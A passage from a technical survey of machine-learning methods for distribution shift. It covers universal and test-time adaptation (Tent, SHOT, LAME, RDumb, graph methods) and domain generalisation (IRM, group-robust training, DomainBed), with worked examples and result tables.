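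Two further experiments complicate the paper's explanations. The paper concludes that GraphRTA becomes more reliable as the number of known topics grows. Scores rose sharply between two and three known topics and varied less between runs with four, but going from three to four lowered the average H-score on five of the six tasks. GraphRTA also worked worst with a graph attention network, scoring 54.17 on DBLP to Citation compared with 62.33 with an ordinary GCN, although Shen and colleagues had suggested that attention was one reason for UAGA's success.

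The H-scores reported on Citation to ACM, 61.39 for UAGA and 62.89 for GraphRTA, can't be compared directly because the two studies used networks with different years, topics and papers. UAGA also has to separate five known topics from four unknown ones, while GraphRTA separates three from two. The only direct comparison is a rerun by GraphRTA's developers, which is a fairer test but not an independent one. In that rerun, UAGA had an accuracy of 52.11% on ACM to DBLP and GraphRTA 62.33%.

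### Universal adaptation

Open-set methods can assume that every source class appears in the target. Universal methods can't, so they have to exclude unknown target inputs *and* source classes that the target lacks. UAN, the network that You and colleagues proposed along with the setting, does this by weighting individual examples, without ever needing a list of shared classes. For a target input, the weight that Lifshitz and Wolf describe is

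w(x) = d(x) − H(p) / log |Yₛ|

where d is the probability that the input comes from the source, H(p) is the entropy of the class prediction, and dividing by the logarithm of the number of source classes puts the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. A target input that looks like the source and has a confident prediction gets a high weight. A robotics paper with d = 0.3 and a scaled entropy of 0.9 gets −0.6.

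For source inputs the sign is reversed. If DBLP has no security papers, ACM's security papers should be easy to recognise as source papers. One might have d = 0.95 and an entropy of 0.05, giving it a weight of −0.9, while a database paper with d = 0.6 and an entropy of 0.3 has a weight of −0.3. Examples from classes that both domains probably contain therefore have more influence on the discriminator's training.

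Other methods replace these scores with distances between features or with optimal transport, and some use pseudo-labels instead of a discriminator. A method that allows for private classes can still perform well when there are none. *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition* (2019) allows private classes in both domains and reports competitive results on closed sets.

### When most source classes are absent

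Most tests of universal adaptation use targets with many new classes and sources with few private ones. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* reverses this. Its "extreme" version of Office-Home has 50 private source classes, 10 shared classes and 5 private target classes, whereas the usual version has 5, 10 and 50. Such problems are common in practice, since people often adapt a model trained on a large general dataset to a narrow task. The table gives average H-scores:

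| Method | Usual split | Extreme split | Extreme split with self-supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 56.6 | 25.8 | 59.3 |
| CMU | 61.6 | 41.5 | – |
| UniOT | 76.6 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| DANCE | 25.0 | 44.6 | – |
| MLNet | – | 61.9 | 64.8 |

UniOT, the best method in the table on the usual split, loses almost 47 points on the extreme split, while DANCE improves. The ranking on the usual split is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on the extreme one. In one extreme task, from product pictures to real photographs, source-only training scored 63.2 and UAN scored 27.3. The paper states that all the leading methods it tested fell below source-only training in such cases, but its own results include a score of 67.7 for MLNet on this task.

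The paper's explanation is *dimensional collapse*. When private source classes dominate training, the network learns features that separate those classes, and the target's features vary in only a few directions. Shared and new target classes then overlap, and the weights become unreliable. When private source classes made up 75% of all classes, partial alignment beat source-only training only if fewer than about 20% of the weights were wrong, but more than half were. When they made up 25%, the threshold rose to about 35%, and around 30% of the weights were wrong.

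The remedy is self-supervised learning on the target inputs, with two losses. An *alignment loss* makes two altered copies of the same image have similar features, and a *uniformity loss* spreads the features of different images apart:

L_uniform = log mean exp(−t · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the features of two images, and t is a fixed constant. The loss is highest when all images have the same features. On one Office-31 task, source training alone scored 64.5. Adding the alignment loss raised the score to 64.6, adding the uniformity loss raised it to 65.1, and adding both raised it to 67.2. The gains are much larger for UAN than for methods based on pseudo-labels, probably because adversarial alignment uses the faulty weights more directly.

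### Newer methods and pretrained models

On the usual splits, progress has slowed. Li and colleagues' 2026 method, JAUA, aligns inputs and labels together and adds pseudo-labelled target inputs gradually, starting with 5% in the first of 20 rounds. Its H-scores are far above UAN's, but barely above those of its closest rivals:

| Dataset | UAN | Best rival in the paper | JAUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 63.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
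| Office-Home | 56.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| VisDA | 30.5 | 61.6 | 62.0 |

Those rivals do not include UniOT, a 2022 method. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse* reports scores for it of 91.2 on Office-31 and 76.6 on Office-Home, both slightly higher than JAUA's. Detecting new classes remains difficult on VisDA, where JAUA recognises only 52.6% of unknown images. Work on extreme splits and automatic thresholds has probably added more than these small gains, because it deals with conditions that a practitioner can't rule out in advance.

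*Tackling Dimensional Collapse* mentions 2023 work that applied pretrained models, including the vision-language model CLIP, to universal adaptation. CLIP compares an image with written descriptions, so it can classify images from a list of class names with few or no labelled source examples. If someone suspects that the target contains a particular new class, they can add its name to the list. To handle classes nobody suspected, the model still needs a rule for rejecting images that match none of the names well.

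These models also make "unknown" harder to define. A class missing from the source labels may well have appeared in the pretraining data, especially if it is an everyday object like those in Office-Home. A good score on such a benchmark may therefore overstate how well the model would detect something that rarely appears online, such as a new kind of machine fault.

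## When target data arrives only after training

Suppose someone trains a topic classifier on ACM and receives DBLP papers only later. The shift is unknown during training, as in OOD generalisation, but the model can learn from unlabelled target inputs before it makes predictions, as in domain adaptation. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) calls ordinary unsupervised adaptation easier but more restrictive, because the resulting model works only for the target it was prepared for. Adapting after training removes that restriction, so the same ACM model can adapt to DBLP and later to another archive.

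By the time target data arrives, the source data is usually no longer available, so the learner can't compare the two domains directly. Xiao and Snoek report that the large majority of test-time methods deal with covariate shift. No method in this section could tell the two worlds of the ledger library apart.

### A stored set, a single batch or a stream

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three cases by how the target inputs arrive:

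| Case | Inputs available for adaptation | What carries over | Can earlier predictions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-free adaptation | The whole stored set, as often as needed | Everything | Yes, because final predictions come after adaptation |
| Single-batch adaptation | One batch, or even one input | Nothing, since the next batch starts from the original model | No |
| Online adaptation | Each batch once, in order | What the model has learned, but not the inputs | No |

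Someone with a year of DBLP papers on disk is in the first case, and a service that labels each paper on arrival is in the third. A method designed for one case can often be used in another. For example, an online method can make several passes over a stored set, and a single-batch method becomes an online one if it keeps its changes to the model from one batch to the next.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

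Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which put each feature on a standard scale:

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training data, and γ and β are trained weights. If every target photograph is foggy, the old μ and σ no longer centre the features, and later layers receive values unlike those in training. The simplest remedy is to recompute μ and σ from the target inputs, which requires no labels or training.

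A small batch gives a poor estimate of both. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the source and target statistics:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

Here n is the number of target inputs, and N is the number of inputs the source statistics count for. With a source mean of 10, a target mean of 4, N = 16 and n = 8, the new mean is 8. The same formula gives the new variance.

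On ImageNet-C, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images. Using all 50,000 images with the same corruption raised it to 50.7%. The gain depends on the model. The error score barely changed for one network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, from 51.7 to 51.6, and rose from 45.7 to 47.3 for a larger one.

The method also assumes that a batch contains a normal mixture of classes. Suppose a feature is 1 for database papers and −1 for all others. If a batch contains only database papers, the feature's mean is 1. Subtracting that mean sets the feature to 0 for every paper, which removes the information that identified the class.

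### Tent: minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a training step. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. Recompute μ and σ from the batch.
2. Predict a label for each input.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Adjust γ and β by one gradient step to lower it.

All other weights stay fixed, so Tent changes less than 1% of the model. Tent minimises entropy because confident predictions are more often right and entropy rises with the severity of a corruption. It updates the model after making predictions, so each update helps only the next batch unless the model processes the current one twice. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0% online and 42.3% when it could adapt to the stored images first. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave 49.9%.

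Tent can also increase a model's error. It cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% when adapting from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, but in the opposite, harder direction it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent relies on confident predictions being mostly right, and in that direction they were not. A method that trained on both domains together had an error of 38.7% on the same task.

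### How a one-sided batch causes collapse

Suppose a model scores each paper and converts the score to a probability of the label "databases" with the logistic function. Database papers score 2 and other papers score −2. For simplicity, adaptation can change only a shift b, which the model adds to every score.

In a batch with five papers of each kind, raising b makes the database papers more certain and the others less certain. The two effects on entropy cancel at b = 0, so the model stays as it is. In a batch with nine database papers and one other, the nine outweigh the one, and each gradient step raises b:

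| Shift b | P("databases"), database paper | P("databases"), other paper | Average entropy | Right in this batch | Right in a balanced batch | Information-maximisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.37 | 10 of 10 | 100% | −0.13 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 0.23 | 10 of 10 | 100% | −0.13 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 0.09 | 9 of 10 | 50% | −0.05 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 0.03 | 9 of 10 | 50% | −0.01 |

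Entropy falls throughout, and accuracy on this batch never drops below 90%. The damage becomes obvious only when a more balanced batch arrives and the model labels everything "databases". By then every prediction is confident, so further entropy minimisation won't undo the damage.

The last column subtracts the entropy of the average prediction, as in the information-maximisation loss from the section on unchanged classes. That loss is lowest at a shift of about 0.5, where the predictions for all ten papers are still right, so minimising it would have stopped the collapse.

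### SHOT: information maximisation with pseudo-labels

SHOT, from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, uses this loss on a stored target set. It keeps the source model's last layer fixed and retrains the feature extractor, so that target features come to fit the old classifier. It also adds pseudo-labels, because a prediction of 40% for one class and 30% for the right one would otherwise drift towards the wrong class. SHOT makes them as follows:

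1. Average the target features for each class, weighting each input by its predicted probability for that class.
2. Label every input with the class whose average is nearest.
3. Recompute the averages from these labels, and label the inputs once more.

The labels then depend on how the target inputs cluster as well as on the old decision boundary. SHOT repeats the procedure after each pass through the data. The accuracies below, in per cent, show the contribution of each part:

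| | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy only | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Information maximisation | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| With pseudo-labels (SHOT) | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, minimising entropy alone left accuracy 5 points below that of the unadapted model, but adding the diversity term brought it to 10 points above. SHOT also beat the methods in the paper's comparison that had access to the source images. For VisDA, SHOT requires sharing a 173-megabyte model instead of a 7.9-gigabyte dataset.

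### Test-time training: an auxiliary task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, avoid relying on the model's own predictions. Their network has a shared feature extractor with two branches. One predicts the object in an image, and the other predicts whether the image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The network learns both tasks during source training.

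When a test image arrives, the program rotates it, so the right answer to the second task is known. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on that task to update the shared extractor, predicts the object, and then discards the changes. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in ten classes, the online version had an average error of 20.4% at the highest severity, compared with 22.6% for a related method that had the whole unlabelled test set during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the related method needs features that suit both domains, while theirs can adapt its features to the target alone.

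The auxiliary task has to be relevant to the main one, meaning that a step that lowers the rotation loss should also tend to lower the classification loss. On video frames, test-time updates raised the network's accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 22.4%, but left it at 70.2% for aeroplanes, for which Sun and colleagues consider rotation less meaningful. Test-time training also requires control over the original training, so it can't adapt an ordinary downloaded model.

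### LAME: correcting the outputs

LAME leaves the whole network fixed and changes only its predictions. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, look for probabilities that stay close to the model's own but agree among inputs with similar features. If qᵢₖ is the model's probability of class k for input i, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity of inputs i and j, LAME repeats the update

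zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ · exp( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ )

until the corrected probabilities z settle. Suppose the model gives a paper a 45% chance of being about databases, and two papers with similar features 90% each. With similarities of 1, the first update multiplies 0.45 by e^1.8 and the 0.55 for "other" by e^0.2, which raises the paper's probability of "databases" to 80%.

LAME carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. It also needs roughly half the running time and memory of methods that retrain weights. It works best when a batch contains many inputs of the same class, which is where Tent is weakest. On shuffled, balanced batches it gives no noticeable benefit, and in the worst cases it loses about half a point.

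### Small and ordered batches

Boudiaf and colleagues tested several methods in seven scenarios, including class-ordered images and video, where consecutive frames show the same object. They chose one group of settings per method on separate validation scenarios, since an operator doesn't know in advance what will arrive. SHOT-IM is SHOT without its pseudo-labels, run online. Average accuracies in per cent were:

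| Network | No adaptation | Tent | SHOT-IM | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 67.7 | 54.0 | 65.3 | 71.2 |

Settings that worked well in one scenario could lower Tent's accuracy by up to 66 points in another. In one stream ordered by class, accuracy collapsed at two of three learning rates, and the entropy curves were not usable as a warning.

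### Long streams and resetting

Studies of longer streams disagree about which methods keep working. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren, 2022) found that Tent performed best over short periods and CoTTA performed best over long ones, while recomputing statistics was the most reliable method. CoTTA trains all the weights, averages them over time, and randomly restores a few to their original values.

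Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, ran much longer tests. Each stream has 7.5 million ImageNet images, and one corruption gradually gives way to another while the difficulty stays constant. One of the datasets that Kerssies and colleagues used has only 165,000 images in total, which may explain the disagreement. The accuracies here, in per cent, are for ResNet-50:

| Method | Easy streams | Medium streams |
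|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RDumb (periodic reset) | 49.3 | 38.9 |

EATA minimises entropy only on confident, varied inputs and penalises large changes to the weights. Without the penalty, it looked stable at 43.8% over 750,000 images but fell to 1.1% on the medium streams. Even with the penalty, EATA lowered a vision transformer's score from 42.0% to 38.5%, whereas RDumb raised it to 50.2%.

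RDumb chooses inputs as EATA does, but without the penalty, and resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This works because adaptation is fast. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy isn't very sensitive to the interval. Resetting every 500 to 2,000 batches gave between 46.0% and 46.7% on separate corruptions, although resetting every 125 gave 42.1%.

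Resetting limits how long damage can last, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. On the hardest streams, one transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single interval suits every case. In its experiments, the long-stream problem also occurs on artistic pictures and DomainNet's drawings and paintings, so artificial corruptions aren't the only cause.

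### New classes in the stream

The streams above contain no new classes, so results on them don't apply to an archive where robotics papers start to appear. Entropy minimisation is poorly suited to handling new classes. A robotics paper might get a 30% probability for networking and less for every other topic. Tent will push the prediction towards networking, which removes the uncertainty that an open-set method would use to mark the paper "unknown".

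SHOT has an open-set version for stored data. On Office-Home, with 25 known classes and 40 new ones, it scored 72.8%, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method. This score is the average accuracy over 26 classes, with all the new ones counted as a single unknown class. The unknown class therefore has far less influence than in the H-score, so a good score is only weak evidence that the method detects new classes.

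### The picture in 2026

Recent evaluations still find that adaptation helps on average and fails in identifiable conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested recomputed statistics, Tent and a version of EATA on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each method did worse than the source model on six or seven of them. Most of these failures occurred on mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the source model was already very accurate. Accuracy rose steadily with batch size for recomputed statistics and the version of EATA, but not for Tent.

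None of the three collapsed in a stream of 256 batches, but this is weak evidence that they would keep working in a permanent service. The streams in *RDumb* were about 117,000 batches long, and some methods lasted a long time before failing.

Test conditions have become more realistic. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes changing class proportions, single-image batches and mixed corruptions, and covers vision transformers and CLIP as well as ResNet-50. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine methods under time pressure. Its unadapted ResNet-50 takes about 38.7 milliseconds per batch, and the benchmark sets its time parameter at 39.9. A method that computes gradients for every batch will struggle to run that fast.

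Much of the interest in adapting large pretrained models has moved to methods that don't change the weights. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tested one on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, using language models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The method raised accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest model and 4.9 points for one with 70 billion parameters. In the models with at least 32 billion, it removed 41% to 54% of the remaining errors. These gains are large, but the experiment doesn't compare a source with a shifted target, so it is better evidence that the method improves answers at test time than that it copes with shift.

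### Adapting a graph instead of the model

Tent needs batch normalisation layers, which many GNNs lack. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces GTrans, which keeps the GNN fixed and edits the target graph. GTrans adds a learned correction to the node features and removes a limited number of edges.

Without labels, GTrans needs another loss to guide the edits. It makes one copy of the graph with some edges randomly dropped and another with the features shuffled among the nodes. It then edits the graph so that each node's representation is close to its counterpart in the first copy and far from its counterpart in the second. Five or ten gradient steps are enough.

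Jin and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the classification loss if the gradients of the two losses are positively correlated. This resembles the condition for test-time training, and an operator can't check it without target labels. With a GCN, the average scores in per cent were:

| Graph and shift | No adaptation | Tent | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora citations, artificial shift | 91.6 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
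| Elliptic transactions, later periods | 50.9 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| arXiv papers, later years | 38.6 | 39.3 | 41.6 |
| Twitch, other networks | 59.9 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| Facebook, other networks | 54.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 |

Across four types of GNN and six datasets, GTrans beat the unadapted model in 20 of 24 cases. Three of the four losses were on the Facebook networks. Under distribution shift, adapting the GNN's weights with the same loss gave similar results, so editing the graph isn't clearly better. Editing the graph has a larger advantage when the data is damaged. With random features on 30% of Cora's test nodes, GTrans raised accuracy from 44.3% to 67.4%, but in that experiment it also used the labelled training data.

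Unlike GTrans, Test-Time Structural Alignment (TSA) directly addresses a change in which classes link to each other. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, store a small table from training that gives, for nodes of each class, the share of their neighbours that belong to each class. At test time, TSA estimates the same table for the target from pseudo-labels and weights each message between nodes by the source share divided by the target share.

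In the earlier example, where 80% of neighbours share a class in the source and 20% do in the target, TSA would multiply messages within a class by 4 and messages between classes by 1/4, which restores the mixture that the fixed GNN was trained on. StruRW and Pair-Align instead change the source to resemble the target, which requires retraining the model.

Wrong pseudo-labels do more harm here because the GNN can't adjust to faulty weights. If 20% were wrong at random, the weight within a class would be about 2 instead of 4. TSA therefore applies the weights only where the predictions for both nodes have low entropy. It also learns how much to rely on a node's own representation versus its neighbours', since averaging over more neighbours removes more noise. Finally, it applies an ordinary test-time method to the decision boundary.

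Hsu and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over earlier graph methods on four real datasets, including citation networks and particle collisions. The low-entropy rule is still vulnerable when the model is confident but wrong. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead edits the hidden representations of the most uncertain nodes and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### When to stop adapting

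An operator without labels should keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it on the same inputs. The clearest warning sign is that the adapted model's predictions concentrate on a few classes while the frozen model's do not. The adapted model's predictions alone are not enough, because a stream may really contain only database papers for a while. If both models' predictions narrow, a few classes probably dominate the batches, and it is safer to pause weight updates or switch to LAME.

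The collapse example shows that falling entropy is not evidence that adaptation is working. Growing weights don't give early warning of failure either, since Press and colleagues found that the weights exploded only after accuracy had collapsed.

If the operator may keep a few labelled source examples, the model's accuracy on them provides another check. Adaptation can cause some harmless loss of accuracy on these examples, but a fall towards chance level suggests collapse. A few dozen fresh target labels are better still, because the operator can use them to compare the adapted and frozen models directly.

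Sometimes it is best not to adapt the model, because when the target's feature statistics are close to the source's, the original model is probably still accurate and adaptation would help little. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between the two sets of statistics correlates well with error on corrupted images. It can also be best to leave individual predictions unchanged. In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), a correction method for a vision transformer replaced right answers with wrong ones in about 3% of the cases examined, mostly where the leading classes were nearly tied. Keeping the original answer in near-ties would avoid many of those errors but would also lose some successful corrections.

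## When no target data is available

Developers sometimes have to finish a model before any target data exists. A company may sell one diagnostic model to hospitals it has not yet signed up, or build an ACM-trained topic classifier into software for archives that have yet to be chosen. The learner then has only source data and an assumption about what will stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that every method for this setting makes such an assumption and nobody can test it in advance.

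In the table, Rₑ is the average loss on source domain e.

| Method | What training minimises | Assumption about future targets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | The average of Rₑ | They resemble the pooled sources |
| Group-robust training | The largest Rₑ | They mix the source groups in unknown proportions |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | The average of Rₑ plus a penalty on its variance | They differ in the same ways as the sources, perhaps by more |
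| Feature matching | The average of Rₑ plus the distance between the sources' features | Features that look alike across sources will look alike in the target and keep their labels |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | The average of Rₑ, provided one last layer is optimal in every source | Some features keep the same relation to the label |
| Augmentation | The average loss on altered copies of the source data | They differ in ways that the alterations imitate |
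| Broad pretraining | The average of Rₑ, starting from a model trained on far more varied data | The pretrained features already suit them |

### The coloured-digits experiment

An experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows how much the choice of assumption matters. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The label follows the digit, except that the experimenters flip it at random for 25% of the images. They then colour each image red or green, so that colour usually agrees with the label in the sources and usually disagrees in the target:

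| Domain | Colour agrees with label | Digit agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Source 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Target | 10% | 75% |

In the pooled sources, the best rule is to follow the colour, which is right for 85% of source images but only 10% of target images. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | Sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
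| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

ERM's source accuracy is above 85%, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of a model trained without colour information.

### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training minimises the largest loss among the source groups. If a model has an error rate of 5% in one group and 12% in another, its error rate on any mixture of the two is at most 12%. The groups can be whole domains or smaller subsets, such as each combination of bird and background in the waterbird photographs.

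This does not help with the coloured digits. Colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in every mixture of the two sources, so it remains the better predictor. The IRM paper shows that, under mild technical conditions, minimising the worst source loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the source losses. Minimising the worst loss can therefore prepare a model for targets that lie between the sources, but not for one where the correlation reverses.

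Like importance weighting, group-robust training does little for a large network that fits every training example. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method needs either early stopping or much stronger regularisation than usual. With that change, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

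### Matching features among the sources

DANN and MMD can also compare source domains with each other. Another option, CORAL, matches the means and covariances of their features.

With the coloured digits, matching whole feature distributions gives the network no reason to ignore colour. About half the images have each label, so about half are red in every domain and the colour distributions already match. Matching within each class works better. In the class that is usually red, 80% of images are red in source 1 and 90% in source 2, so a penalty on that difference discourages the use of colour. According to the IRM paper, such a method could solve this task but would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains, because it would then penalise the useful feature as well.

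### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is optimal in every source domain:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over w and Φ, where w must minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for every e

The digit meets this condition, but colour does not, because the best prediction for a red image is more confident in source 2 than in source 1.

This problem is hard to solve directly, since each condition contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the prediction itself and fixes w at 1. It then penalises any domain in which a different w would do better:

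Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty can be illustrated by coding the label, digit group and colour each as +1 or −1 and using squared error as the loss. The best multiple of colour for predicting the label is 0.6 in source 1 and 0.8 in source 2, so pooled training on colour alone gives 0.7. The best multiple of digit group is 0.5 in both sources.

| Prediction | Total source loss | Total squared slope |
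|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 × digit | 1.50 | 0 |

The IRMv1 objective is lower for the digit rule than for the other rule only if λ is above about 12, so the result depends on choosing λ well. DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, uses each of the three coloured-digit domains as the target in turn. When they chose settings using source data alone, average accuracy was 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. When they used target labels instead, it was 70.2% for IRM and 58.5% for ERM. IRM could find a better model, but the source data alone was not enough to identify the settings that produced it.

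### Objections to IRM and the replies

One objection is that the IRMv1 penalty is too weak. It checks only whether scaling every prediction up or down would help. Suppose the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time instead of 75%, and consider the prediction

0.625 × digit + 0.331 × colour

This rule's slope is zero in every domain, however reliable colour is there. Its total loss on the two sources is 0.54, compared with 0.72 for the best rule that uses only the digit, so IRMv1 selects it. On the target, its loss is 0.76, compared with 0.36 for the digit rule. In this example, the sign of the prediction still follows the digit, so the predicted probabilities are worse but the accuracy is unaffected.

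Kamath and colleagues identified this weakness, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that it can persist even with unlimited data and infinitely many source domains. However, IRMv1 can find the right predictor with the original 25% label noise.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* raises a different problem, which also affects the original objective. The paper assumes that each input combines some invariant features with d *environmental* features, whose relation to the label varies by domain. If the combination is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only when there are more than d source domains. The table shows why, using two environmental features and two sources. It gives each feature's average for one class. The other class has the opposite averages, and the spread is the same everywhere.

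| | Feature A | Feature B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Source 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both sources. A predictor that adds the sum to the invariant features meets IRM's condition and has a lower source loss than the correct one, so IRM selects it. In the target, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third source in which both averages were 1 would have revealed the problem.

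The same paper's nearly invariant nonlinear predictor behaves like ERM on targets far from every source. If the environmental correlations reverse on those targets, its accuracy can be close to zero. IRM is still reliable when the sources nearly cover the possible targets, but ERM should also work in that case.

Several papers respond by changing the method. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) keeps the same model of the data but drops the IRM objective. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, averages the features of a class in each domain, finds the directions in which those averages differ, and removes those directions. In the example, it could remove the difference between A and B with two sources but would need a third to remove their sum. A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only a constant number of domains, however many environmental features there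 are.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the first algorithm to many classes, which reduces the number of domains needed to about d/k + 1 for d environmental features and k classes. With d = 50 and k = 10, that means 6 domains instead of 51. Both algorithms in the 2022 paper can process the features of an existing network, and they raised worst-case accuracy on three real image and text datasets. Their guarantees still depend on the simplified model of the data.

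Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept part of the criticism. They prove that generalisation in linear classification is impossible without strong limits on the shift, and that invariance is not enough even with those limits. To address this, they add an *information bottleneck*, which penalises the amount of information the representation keeps. If the invariant features already determine the label, this penalty favours dropping redundant features.

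In practice the gain may be small. One version, IB-ERM, has a published accuracy of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran it and got 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for ERM.

Researchers have proposed many other variants of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) that penalise differences in loss or gradients, use Bayesian inference, or train several predictors against each other. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) found that large gaps remained between the theoretical requirements of IRM and what the practical versions do.

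### Augmentation and pretraining

Augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its source examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as feature removal, because the model becomes less sensitive to whatever the alterations change. Recolouring every digit at random would make colour useless and turn the coloured-digits task into the greyscale one. Choosing that alteration requires knowing that colour is irrelevant. A bad choice can remove a feature the model needs, as when rotating digits by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9.

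*Mixup* blends whole examples. It might combine 70% of one paper's features with 30% of another's, and label the result 70% "databases" and 30% "networking". This assumes that labels change gradually between examples.

Broad pretraining relies on data collected by others. A model pretrained on millions of drawings and photographs may recognise a drawn dog even if the labelled source has only photographs. But the pretraining data may include images from the supposedly unseen target, which can inflate scores. Because fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, some methods penalise departures from the pretrained model, and others average the weights from many points in training.

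### How hard ERM is to beat

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their DomainBed benchmark to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. With settings chosen from source data, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. IRM scored 66.0% and group-robust training 65.5%. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and say these might also help other methods.

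*Spawrious* (2023) points out that only the coloured digits in DomainBed include a deliberate spurious correlation, so the benchmark is not mainly a test of IRM's assumption. In the other datasets, a dog has the same label whether it appears in a photograph or a cartoon. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations to medical data and found that specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlations were extreme. Even then, these methods did much worse than a model that could ignore the correlation.

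By 2026, several methods do better than ERM, but IRM and feature matching are not among them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives average accuracies on four DomainBed datasets:

| Method | Network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 52.2 |
| DANN | ResNet-50 | 52.2 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 58.1 |
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 59.8 |
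| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 61.9 |
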